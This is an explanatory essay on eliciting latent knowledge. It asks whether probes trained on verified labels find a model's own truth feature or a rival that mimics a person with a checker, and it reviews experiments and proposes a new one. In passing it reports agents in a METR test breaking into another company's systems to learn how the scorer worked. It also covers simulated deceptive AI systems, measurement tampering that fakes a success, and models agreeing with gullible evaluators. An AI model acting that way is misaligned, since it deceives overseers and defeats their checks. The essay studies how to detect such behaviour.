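Burns expected one to three bits of uncertainty to remain after the search, meaning two to eight candidates, since each bit of information halves the number of candidates. He thought that ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. He also thought that narrowing the candidates to a short list might be almost the full problem. He called his hypotheses tentative and expected some of them to be wrong.

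### Would the checking-human feature be on the list?

Burns argues that there are few candidates because few would be useful to a model that predicts text. Such a model gains from working out whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but gains little from working out whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it, unless the prompt is about him.

By that standard, a model that predicts text may seldom need the checking-human feature. If it already represents truth and unaided human belief, it would combine them only to predict a writer who checks whatever they can, such as an engineer who reports test results and guesses about the rest. It could work out that writer's views when needed instead of representing them on every input.

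Training against automatic graders gives a model more reason to represent the combination of human and checker. When a unit test or a proof checker supplies the reward, the model scores better if it can predict what the grader accepts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. For tasks without an automatic grader, developers often reward the same model according to human ratings. After both kinds of training, a model has reason to predict the checker's verdict where there is a checker and people's approval everywhere else. This is close to the definition of the checking-human feature, but the match is imperfect because raters also approve answers that merely please them. The model might also keep two separate features instead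 of one.

The search could also miss the checking-human feature. Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature, then looking for another that has a low loss but doesn't correlate with the first, and so on. On a set of checkable questions, truth and the checking-human feature give identical verdicts, so this search would never list both. Suppose people can check half of the questions, and their unaided beliefs are firm but right only half the time. Truth and unaided belief then have a correlation of 0, and the checking-human feature has a correlation of 0.5 with each. Once the search finds either truth or the checking-human feature, a strict rule against correlation keeps the other off the list. To list both, developers would have to accept correlated features, and many more candidates would then qualify.

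Burns argued that truth would be among the features. Suppose a prompt contains a series of questions that are too hard for people, each followed by the correct answer. A good predictor should continue with correct answers to similar questions, and it helps to represent whether an answer is true, as a fact about the writer. Verified answers are the obvious material for such a prompt, but they fit a writer who knows the truth and an ordinary person with a checker equally well. Both would answer the next checkable question correctly, but they would differ on a question about a faked diamond. Human writing contains many people who check their answers and no superhuman author, so the model may well infer the person with the checker.

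Burns took part of this problem into account. He suggested that developers could word the prompt so that the model gives some probability to a truthful superhuman writer, and the model would then benefit from predicting what that writer would say. He also guessed that current models may represent roughly what a human would call true and nothing beyond that. If so, truth would not be among the candidates for a current model.

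### Models of other believers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubted that there would be few candidates. In a post about their paper, they gave a more than 95 percent chance that contrast-consistent search would not directly help with alignment, and about a 70 percent chance that the wider family of label-free consistency methods would not help. They called their reasons for expecting many candidates conceptual and said they had no solid empirical evidence.

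Farquhar and colleagues expect a very capable model to simulate many other agents and to represent their knowledge in much the same way as its own. Some of these agents could be nearly identical to the model. To consider whether it is wrong about a claim, a model might simulate an agent that disagrees with it only about that claim. A feature that tracked this agent's beliefs would match every verified label on other subjects but give the wrong answer to the question developers care about. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a human simulator need not be limited to human abilities. It predicts what people will expect to see, including what they learn with superhuman tools, and the checking-human feature is a modest example.

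Farquhar and colleagues also question whether a short list of candidates would help. If all the candidates are plausible, it isn't obvious how developers would recognise the model's own knowledge, and a limited set of known facts may not separate simulated agents that disagree about important predictions. The model's own knowledge also may not appear under every prompt. They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of simulated agents. They could not think of a property that would identify such a difference, but said that a demonstration of one inside a model would substantially change their minds.

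In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes building such a difference into the training data. Verified facts would appear in one syntax and people's claims in another, so developers could ask for what the model believes separately from what a human would say. Bengio expects a system that may withhold what it knows but won't lie, and he doesn't claim to solve ELK fully.

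The difficulty with the checking-human feature is how a model extends the syntax for verified facts to statements that nobody can verify. The model could learn that the syntax means "true" or that it means "passed the developers' verification". If the verification is sound, no verified fact in the training data distinguishes the two meanings.

### Could there be exponentially many?

Another reply to Burns is that the number of truth-like features could grow exponentially with the size of the model's activations. Suppose a model stores d unrelated facts, each in its own number, which is +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A linear probe gives each number a weight. If every weight is either +1 or −1, the probe gives a firm verdict on every statement and the opposite verdict on its negation, so all 2ᵈ choices of weights are truth-like. With three facts there are eight such probes. One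 is right about everything, one is wrong about everything, and six are right about some facts and wrong about others.

The critic who proposed this construction doubted that real networks store facts in quite this way. He thought they were more likely to store groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. If a network learned to use truth only late in training, it could combine existing groups with the right signs instead of building a new feature. Every other choice of signs would also be a truth-like feature, so a few hundred groups would give 2 to the power of a few hundred candidates.

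Here a verified label settles the sign of one group, and more labels from the same group eliminate no more candidates. If rivals disagreed with truth at random, each label would eliminate about half of those left. Suppose there are 300 groups and developers can verify facts in 40 of them. One label from each of the 40 would leave 2²⁶⁰ candidates, or about 2 × 10⁷⁸, and further labels would not reduce that number. One of the remaining candidates has the right signs in the 40 checkable groups and the signs of human belief in the other 260. This is the checking-human feature, and a linear probe could read it even if the model never used that combination.

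One objection is that a network has too few parameters for so many features. If each layer's activations consist of d numbers, each layer has on the order of d² weights, and the best number of layers grows roughly with the logarithm of d. The number of features should therefore grow no faster than about d² log d.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a larger figure, but for how many features the activations have room to hold. It proves that d numbers can hold m features in a form that linear probes can read if d is at least about k² log m, where k is the largest number of features active at once. For a fixed k, doubling d squares the number of features that fit. The theorem doesn't show that a network has enough weights to compute those features. It also assumes that only a few are active at a time. Features that give independent verdicts on every statement are always active,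 and linear probes can read at most d of those exactly.

The two sides are partly counting different things. The parameter argument limits the number of features a model computes, while the construction concerns the number of probes developers could build from those features, and d stored features are enough for 2ᵈ probes. So Burns's first hypothesis could be true of the features a model uses even if a search for low-loss probes returned an enormous number of combinations. Developers would then need another way to rule out most of them, such as a penalty on complicated reporters.

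Stricter logical tests would remove some of the combinations. For example, developers could require that a feature never label "A and B" true while labeling A false. But if n facts are logically independent, all 2ⁿ ways of calling them true or false are consistent, so logical tests can't rule any of them out. A very strict test could also exclude the feature that developers want. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligent system would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them is extremely demanding, even approximately.

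### The confidence test

Even if the list is short, developers first have to work out which direction of each feature means "true", because a probe and its reverse have the same loss. Burns and colleagues suggested using conjunctions for this. If half of all statements are true and A and B are unrelated, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, so the truth feature should classify about 25 percent of such pairs as true, or about 75 percent if its direction is reversed. This test needs no labels, but it doesn't help rule out the checking-human feature, because people also accept a conjunction less often than its parts.

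Burns proposed using confidence to separate truth from human belief. On a question that the model can answer and people can't, a feature that copies human belief should give a probability of about 50 percent, while the truth feature should give one close to 0 or 100 percent. Developers only have to choose questions that people can't answer, and don't need to know the answers themselves.

On factoring problems, this test separates the truth feature from the unaided-human feature but not from the checking-human feature, because a person with a checker is also confident. The test is more useful where no check exists. For a large formula that the model has found to be unsatisfiable but that has no known short proof of unsatisfiability, the truth feature gives "satisfiable" a probability of nearly 0 and the checking-human feature gives it 0.5, so the test can tell them apart without labels.

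The contrast-consistent loss already rewards this kind of confidence. If one question in ten is an open problem of this sort, and both features give 0.95 and 0.05 to a statement and its negation on the rest, the average loss is 0.0025 for truth and about 0.027 for the checking-human feature.

The test fails where people are confidently wrong. The table gives invented but typical values for four statements.

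| Statement | Truth feature | Checking-human feature | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The smallest prime factor of 201,971,023 ends in 3" | 0.98 | 0.98 | no difference |
| "This formula is satisfiable" (it isn't, and no short proof exists) | 0.03 | 0.50 | favours truth |
| "The diamond is in the vault" (a thief has left a convincing fake) | 0.03 | 0.98 | no difference in confidence |
| "The diamond is in the vault" (the model suspects tampering but is unsure) | 0.60 | 0.98 | favours the human |

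In the third row the features contradict each other, but both are confident, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. People who think they have all the relevant information will usually be in this position, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the fourth row the test picks the wrong feature, because the model represents a doubt that hasn't occurred to the person. If one question in five were like this, the average loss would be about 0.034 for the truth feature and 0.0025 or less for the checking-human feature.

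Developers can avoid the last two rows by testing only on questions whose answers people admit they don't know. If the list contained only truth and the checking-human feature, a few dozen open formulas would then be enough to show which was which, and the result would carry over to the vault.

The patchwork described earlier is harder to distinguish from truth. It matches the model's own answers in mathematics and human belief about everything else, so its confidence about open formulas doesn't give it away. To rule it out, developers would need questions about the physical world whose answers people admit they don't know, such as whether two distant parts of a newly sequenced protein touch when it folds. Questions from each further subject of this kind would rule out another patchwork. The remaining rival matches the model's answers wherever people are unsure and human belief wherever they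 are confident. It would pass every version of the test, although it would need some way to tell how sure people are.

Confidence also doesn't prove knowledge. For example, a feature that tracks whether a question contains the letter k is confident about every question. The confidence test needs verified labels to eliminate features like that, but it can eliminate the feature that simulates a human running the checker, which the labels can't. Together, the test and the labels leave only rivals that differ from truth on questions where no check exists but people are still confident.

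### A test for simulated liars

Burns also considered a feature that tracks what a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers don't share, would say. Such a system has all the model's knowledge, so this feature is as confident as the one that tracks the truth, and the confidence test can't tell them apart.

His proposal uses the disagreements between the two features. If one is the truth and the other is the simulated system's answers, the simulated system is lying exactly where they differ. Burns conjectured that developers could get the simulation to represent when it is lying, because lying has to be deliberate. Developers could then train a small classifier on the representations behind each feature's answers to predict the disagreements, and the representations that gave better predictions should be the liar's. Burns assumed that the simulated system doesn't know about the test,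 and he offered the idea as a rough sketch.

The test doesn't transfer to the checking-human feature, because the simulated person isn't lying. They believe that the diamond is in the vault, and nothing in their view of the situation indicates that they are mistaken. A representation of what really happened includes the theft and the convincing fake, which make it easy to predict that a person will be fooled. The disagreements would therefore be easier to predict from the representations behind the truth feature, and developers who applied Burns's rule would mistake the truth feature for the lying one.

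Reversing the rule would work only if developers already knew that the rival reporter was mistaken, not deceptive. Even then, the result would depend on how the model computes the rival. The filtered truth reporter reads the truth first, then discards it wherever people couldn't check it. Its computation, like a liar's, contains both the truth and the reason for departing from it. A reporter that simulates the person from the footage alone computes neither the truth nor a reason to depart from it.

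### Acting only when every candidate approves

Developers may not have to choose among the candidates, because they could require every candidate feature to mark a plan as safe before carrying it out. Christiano and colleagues recommend a version of this in practice while ELK remains unsolved. They would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely to fail by copying human judgment, so when reporters disagree, developers should listen to the one that gives a warning people wouldn't have given. Developers could then experiment freely with penalties, since a penalty that accidentally favoured the human simulator in some reporters would do little harm if others stayed honest.

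If the truth feature is among the candidates and the model correctly represents a plan as harmful, at least one candidate flags the plan and the rule blocks it. This holds even if nobody can tell which candidate is the truth feature, so the tie between truth and the checking-human feature no longer matters for catching harmful plans.

Its price is false alarms. Suppose developers consider 1,000 plans for the vault, in these invented numbers:

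| Plan | Number | Truth feature | Checking-human feature | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and looks harmless | 880 | approves | approves | go ahead |
| Harmless but looks alarming | 60 | approves | objects | reject |
| Harmful and looks alarming | 25 | objects | objects | reject |
| Harmful but looks harmless | 35 | objects | approves | reject |

Developers who relied on the checking-human feature alone would carry out 915 plans, 35 of them harmful. Under the unanimity rule, they would carry out 880 plans, all harmless, and give up 60 good ones, such as one that covers the camera for a minute to clean its lens.

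*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a related rule that generates outputs from two models and abstains when they differ too much. The bound on how often it abstains depends on the statistical distance between the models. It never has to abstain if they are identical, and it always abstains if they have no possible outputs in common. For the two features in the table, the corresponding distance is the 95 plans on which they disagree, and the reason to have the rule is that 35 of those plans are harmful.

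Rejecting a plan isn't always safe, either. A self-driving car that stops to ask for help during an evasive manoeuvre may cause the accident it was trying to avoid.

Verified labels are more clearly useful here than for choosing a single feature. Developers can use them to remove the vote of any candidate that gets checkable facts wrong, which reduces false alarms, without having to separate truth from the checking-human feature. But a faulty checker is also more dangerous here. If it made even one mistake that the model could predict, developers who removed every candidate that disagreed with a label would remove the truth feature and keep the checking-human feature, and the 35 harmful plans would go ahead.

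A large number of candidates can make the rule useless. If each candidate objects to a harmless plan 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two candidates will both approve 98 percent of harmless plans. A hundred candidates will all approve 37 percent, and 1,024 will all approve about 0.003 percent. Real candidates would often object to the same odd-looking plans, so the loss would be smaller. But the 2²⁶⁰ combinations of fact groups include every choice of signs, so half of them object to any plan whose safety depends on an unlabelled group, and developers could never act on such a plan.

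The critic who proposed the exponential construction offered a unanimity rule as the way around it. It scores a plan by looking for its most coherent opponent:

badness(x) = the highest consistency of any predictor that classifies x differently from obviously good plans

If the plan is acceptable on every coherent and prominent view, only incoherent predictors classify it as unacceptable, and its badness score is low. If the model represents the plan as harmful, the truth feature is a coherent predictor that classifies it as unacceptable, and the score is high. A planner could then maximise the predicted outcome minus a large constant times the score.

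This score comes from a search for objections, which is a problem because Christiano and colleagues warned that their own rule would fail as soon as training optimised any reporter to give alarming answers or to be different for the sake of difference. The method then depends on how much the consistency requirement excludes. Under the contrast-consistent loss, it excludes nothing in principle, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any classification, there is a probe with zero loss that produces it. The critic accepted that developers would also need to restrict the search to simple or prominent predictors without excluding truth.

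*Safety cases for Pessimism* treats the same trade-off as a matter of degree. It considers a reporter that matches the training data but answers that the diamond is gone whenever plausible models disagree about it. If an adversary can construct a plausible account of how every action ends badly, the agent can never act. More training data limits the adversary, because its accounts can't predict bad outcomes for actions people have found to be fine. The degree of pessimism can also fall as the bad reporter becomes more complex.

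So the penalties on reporters only have to bring truth within the range that developers treat as plausible, even if it isn't the simplest reporter. With the invented lengths used earlier, the truth reporter is 5,200 bits long and the patchwork is 1,220, so developers would have to give a vote to reporters almost 4,000 bits longer than the patchwork. A range that wide would include a vast number of reporters that object to harmless plans. If a better penalty reduced the gap to 30 bits, the range could be much narrower.

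Unanimous approval is useful only if at least one of the candidates reports the truth. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that if two experts disagree on a test, at least one has made a mistake, but if they agree completely, they could both be entirely right or entirely wrong. A thousand reporters that all simulate a person watching the footage will agree that the fake diamond is real. The rule therefore still needs Burns's third hypothesis, that truth is among the candidates, and needs the first to hold well enough to keep the number of candidates small.

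Heavy optimisation would weaken the rule further. A planner that searches millions of plans for one that passes on every feature will favour plans where the truth feature is wrong, for example because the probe measures the model's knowledge inaccurately in unusual situations. Like a held-out sensor, the rule is more reliable as a check on a few finished plans than as a target for the search.

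## What have experiments shown?

Researchers have trained probes and language models on data that fit both the truth and a rival, then tested which of the two the trained probe or model follows on new questions. In most of these experiments, the rival is a person, a character or a weaker model without a checker, and verified labels would rule it out. In one set of benchmarks, the rival resembles a person who runs checks.

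Such studies usually report an *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks false items above true ones, as it would if it tracked a rival that is wrong about these items.

### Probes that follow someone's opinion

The theorem about features such as the letter k concerns perfect scores of 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect probes. Take any probe and any yes-or-no classification of the questions. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the classification, replace each of its two scores p by 1 − p, so that 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.05 and 0.95. The new probe has the same loss and gives the chosen classification on every question. (The proof uses a corrected loss that treats scores near 0 and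 near 1 alike.)

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared contrast-consistent search with two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into clusters. They trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting weights.

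Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones after adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and a substantial number of the contrast-consistent probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen verdict from her on each review. The probes matched her verdict and failed to classify the reviews. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model showed the effect this clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

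These two results are weaker evidence about simulated people than they look. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, without tracking Alice's opinion.

A third test avoids this problem because the prompt never gives Alice's view of the item in question. The task was to choose the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly, except that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

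Alice was right about the other thirteen kinds of topic, so no label on those topics could have separated her views from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues used correct labels on them to decide which end of each probe meant "true", and many probes still followed Alice on companies. Truth and the feature for the human who runs the checker are tied in the same way, though Alice has a prejudice rather than a checker. The experiment also used the labels only to choose each probe's direction, so it doesn't show what training on them would have done.

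Canavan and colleagues tested the same idea in 2026 with more methods and more realistic data. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. A line in the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt instead altered the punctuation of one solution, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when it changed the tense, they lost less than 2. The professor is another rival without a checker. He is wrong half the time, so verified labels on the same problems would soon rule him out.

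Canavan and colleagues tested methods for judging whether public statements were factually correct. Every method except a weighted combination of PCA probes gave answers that agreed better with a statement's political leaning than with its accuracy.

Another experiment trained a probe only on labeled "larger than" statements about numbers, which anyone can verify, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 on the 8B model. If the larger model stored mathematical truth separately from everything else, training on numbers should have helped little with commands, so the result is some evidence for a shared feature rather than a patchwork of separate ones. But a feature that tracks what a person would think of the commands might have done as well, because the test was not designed to distinguish truth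 from human opinion.

The other test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method should score the opinions near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. The figure is near 100 percent if all the opinions score near the middle, and 50 percent if both kinds of item get the same range of scores. No label-free method or probe trained on easy labels reached 60 percent, even on the 70B model. Burns's proposal to recognise truth by its confidence only works if undecided features get undecided scores, but these methods gave firm scores to questions with no right answer.

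### Models that err when Bob is named

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to imitate a person who makes systematic mistakes when it names Bob. To produce these, they trained each of eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on twelve sets of questions. For addition, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one higher than it should be. For cities, he thinks a place is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero.

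The main test imitates developers who can label only easy questions. Mallen and colleagues defined the easiest quarter of the questions as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. For addition problems, for example, difficulty increases with the size of the smaller number. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and scored them on Bob's hard ones. The correct answer and what the model is about to output are the same under Alice's name, so every training label fits both, but they differ under Bob's name.

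The probes mostly followed the correct answer. The best method, a linear classifier trained on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method closed about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. It closed 88 percent of the gap for multiplication and 81 percent for addition, but only 49 percent for subtraction.

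Probes on the model's middle layers kept tracking the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as it could on its training questions. Developers could follow the same rule, because it doesn't require labels on the hard questions.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15 percent when they trained it on all the questions, including unlabelled hard ones, as its designers intended.

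This is the most encouraging result for verified labels, because the probes tracked truth even though the training data fit truth and its rival equally well. But the rival was the model's own output, which imitated Bob, who has no tools and gets easy sums wrong. The model has no use for a feature representing Bob's opinion until a prompt names him, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts may never have been exposed to one. A simulated person who runs the checker would agree with Alice on every easy question, and that person's opinion could be as easy to read there as the truth. Mallen and colleagues had also trained the models on the correct answers to hard questions, which probably made truth easier to find than it would be in a model trained only to predict text.

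They also tried to detect Bob without labelled examples of his mistakes. They recorded the scores that probes at every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, and flagged any question whose scores were far from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Christiano asks for this kind of detector in his question about distinguishing mechanisms. But the prompt here contained Bob's name, which makes Bob's questions easier to distinguish from Alice's than faked footage is from honest footage.

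Quirky models are still used in benchmarks such as *MechELK* (2026), which includes 1,200 factual questions with quirky versions of models. Other recent work has tested whether a model holds knowledge that its answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe told valid logical conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964 on trials where the model's answers were right 50.0 percent of the time. The probe was scored on logical structures it had not seen before. Its AUROC was 0.897 even when the wrong conclusion used almost the same words as the right one.

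*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a mathematics problem is solvable and for whether the model will say so. The two probes used different directions in the activations, and the probe for what the model will say was more accurate in every model. Both papers show that a probe can read the truth from a model's activations even when the model's output is wrong. They compare truth only with the model's own answer, so they don't test whether a probe would track truth rather than a person's conclusions.

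### Students trained on a weaker teacher's mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large model would learn the truth or copy a smaller model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the much larger model on those flawed labels. The small model stands for human supervisors, and the large one for a system that knows more than they do. They measured what share of the gap the large model closed between the small model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. If it copied the small model perfectly, the share would be zero.

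With GPT-4 as the student, the share was often above 50 percent on 22 language benchmarks. It was close to zero on chess puzzles with the weakest teachers, and usually about 10 percent for predicting which ChatGPT response people would prefer. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

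The teachers' labels favour truth less than verified labels do. A label that a sound checker confirms fits truth and the feature that simulates the human checker equally well, but a teacher's predictable mistake is evidence for the feature that copies the teacher. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes. On the ChatGPT task, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student kept fitting the labels. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have closed a further 15 points of the gap, but developers couldn't have found that moment without correct labels.

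Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although a larger model should be better able to learn them. A small network's mistakes may be hard for a large one to reproduce. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, students learned more of the truth when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

The main reason to doubt that the result carries over to people is that a system trained on human writing learns a lot about how people go wrong, while GPT-4's training taught it little about how a small model does. Human errors may therefore be far easier to imitate than the errors in this experiment, a problem Burns and colleagues call *imitation saliency*. The small model that acted as the teacher also had no checker, and the experiment did not include a teacher that was right wherever it could check and wrong elsewhere.

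Later theory supports the finding about early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that a strong student shouldn't train for too long on a weak teacher's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student that predicts quantities beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

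In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the prompt describes how gullible the model's evaluator is. In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to judge whether it was right. The reward for rejecting a wrong answer was 1, while the reward for accepting one ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the evaluator's stated gullibility. At the middle of that range, accepting a wrong answer earned the same reward as rejecting it. When the trained model was used, the prompt described a strict evaluator, a kind the model had not seen in training.

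Models trained without these descriptions accepted wrong answers 47.9 percent of the time, about as often as before training. Models trained with them did so 21.6 percent of the time, but the results varied. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. The evaluator in this test accepts false sums, so a calculator could have distinguished its judgments from the truth. The method also trains a model's answers instead of reading its features.

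### Labels that a model invents for itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked "true". Early on, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the set worse, which helps it escape bad starting points. Developers then train the model on the resulting labels.

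The table gives the accuracy on four tasks. The reference labels are correct answers, except in the row on helpful responses, where they are one person's judgments. Wen and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the last task.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the model's own labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
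| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The second and fourth rows are good evidence that the feature does not copy unaided people. The second task consists of questions that many people get wrong, and on the fourth, five human annotators were right only 60 percent of the time. But people could settle all three tasks that have a correct answer by working through the solution, looking up the fact or asking the author. A model that had learned what a person would conclude after checking would have scored the same. That person's conclusions also form a coherent set, so nothing built into the search for labels that predict one another favors the truth over them.

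The method depends on the concept already being prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's own labels did no better than chance, because nothing in its idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. Canavan and colleagues later tested a related method that takes less compute, using data in which another feature was more prominent than truth. Neither it nor any other method they tested was reliable.

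### Checks that can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest published analogue to a simulated human who runs the checker. Each example in its four datasets has a true outcome and several measurements of it. In the *trusted* part of the data, the measurements always match the outcome. In the *untrusted* rest, some examples pass every measurement although the desired outcome didn't happen. Developers know all the measurements but know the true outcome only for the trusted part.

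One dataset turns the vault story into short computer programs. A vault holds a diamond, and a robber and a protector each run several commands on it. Three measurements then record how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. A robber can take the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, or rewrite the command that prints the list. Roger and colleagues built the programs from 29 simple templates that never produce misleading measurements and 76 harder ones that can. Each version of the dataset had 5,000 trusted programs for training and 20,000 untrusted ones. Ten percent of the untrusted programs passed every measurement even though the diamond was gone.

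Here a person who reads the three measurements is right about every trusted program and wrong about every successful theft. Labels on the trusted programs therefore can't separate that person's judgments from the truth, and verified labels have the same problem. But here the checks run on every program, so the person's errors come from unsound checks rather than missing ones.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, reaching an AUROC of 0.97 on the vault programs. They then scored each method on how well it ranked real successes above fakes. The simplest method was to train a probe on the trusted examples, as developers with verified labels would. On a dataset of stories, the probe's AUROC was significantly below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes.

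In those stories an AI system has to earn a certain profit, and an auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the verdict on whether the money was there. A probe trained on the correct outcomes for all examples was nearly perfect, so the problem was more than a lack of knowledge.

Better methods used the untrusted examples too. One trained a probe to recognise examples on which the measurements disagree, on the assumption that disagreement usually signals a failed attempt at tampering and that successful attempts look similar inside the model. It was the best method on the stories, though still far from perfect. Another erased the rival, the direction in the activations that predicts whether all measurements will be positive, and then trained a probe on the trusted labels.

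Developers with verified labels could try the same thing. They can't label uncheckable questions as true or false, but they can ask people what they conclude about them, use the answers to train a probe for the conclusions of the person running the checker, and erase the probe's direction. This might also remove part of the truth feature, because people are often right. In the vault programs, erasing the rival worked best when fakes made up a large share of the examples, which is when the rival and truth agree least.

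Roger and colleagues describe their results on the vault programs inconsistently. In one place they say that four methods beat the simple ones but came nowhere near a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another they say that the four came close to it. On a dataset of computer programs, where the measurements were test cases and the trusted part contained only functions of up to four lines, no method significantly narrowed the gap. The model also predicted the test results poorly on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77, so it may not have been able to identify which functions were wrong.

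### The experiment the argument calls for

None of these experiments trained a probe on verified labels in a model shown to represent both the truth and what a person with a sound checker would conclude, and a limited search found no published experiment that did. Existing designs include most of what such an experiment would need.

The experimenters would need three kinds of statement and a fictional person, Carol. The first kind is about the prime factors of numbers, and Carol has the factors and a calculator. The second is about small logical formulas. The experimenters planted a solution or a contradiction in each formula, but Carol hasn't seen these and believes a formula is satisfiable if it looks loosely constrained. The third is about the vault programs, and Carol sees only the three measurements. She is right about every number and wrong about some formulas and some vaults. The experimenters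 know every answer because they built the items.

The procedure would then have five steps:

1. Train a model to read a statement and then answer one of two questions, "Is it true?" or "What does Carol conclude?" The question comes after the statement, so the model gains by working out both answers as it reads.
2. Confirm that the activations at the end of the statement contain both features, by training one probe on the truth about formulas and vaults and another on Carol's conclusions. If either probe fails, the test can't show a preference.
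3. Train a new probe on verified labels for the number statements alone, half of them true and half false.
4. Choose the layer using those labels only, because a choice based on formulas or vaults would leak the answers.
5. Score the probe on the formulas and vaults about which Carol is wrong, again with half of the statements true and half false.

The fifth step needs programs in which the diamond is safe but the measurements suggest a theft, and the existing vault data contains almost none. Without them, Carol would be wrong only about empty vaults, so a probe that called every vault empty would look like a perfect truth probe.

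The table shows how often an ideal probe for each feature would match the truth, assuming a person without tools guesses about half of the numbers correctly.

| Feature the probe has found | Numbers | Formulas about which Carol is wrong | Vaults about which Carol is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking-human | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Patchwork of mathematical truth and human belief | 100% | 100% | 0% |
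| Unaided-human | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Real results would be less clear-cut, and the experimenters would have to repeat the whole procedure with many separately trained models. Testing one model on thousands of statements would give a precise measurement of that model only. The Alice test on company texts and the arithmetic test with gullible evaluators both gave different results in runs that differed only in their random seed. If all 20 models in a test yielded the truth feature, the experimenters could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent.

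As a control, some models should learn about a Carol without a calculator, who is also wrong about some of the numbers, so the verified labels should rule her out. If probes found truth in those models but followed the Carol with a calculator in the others, the likely cause would be that the labels fit her as well as they fit the truth. If probes missed truth in both, the problem would be in the probe or the model.

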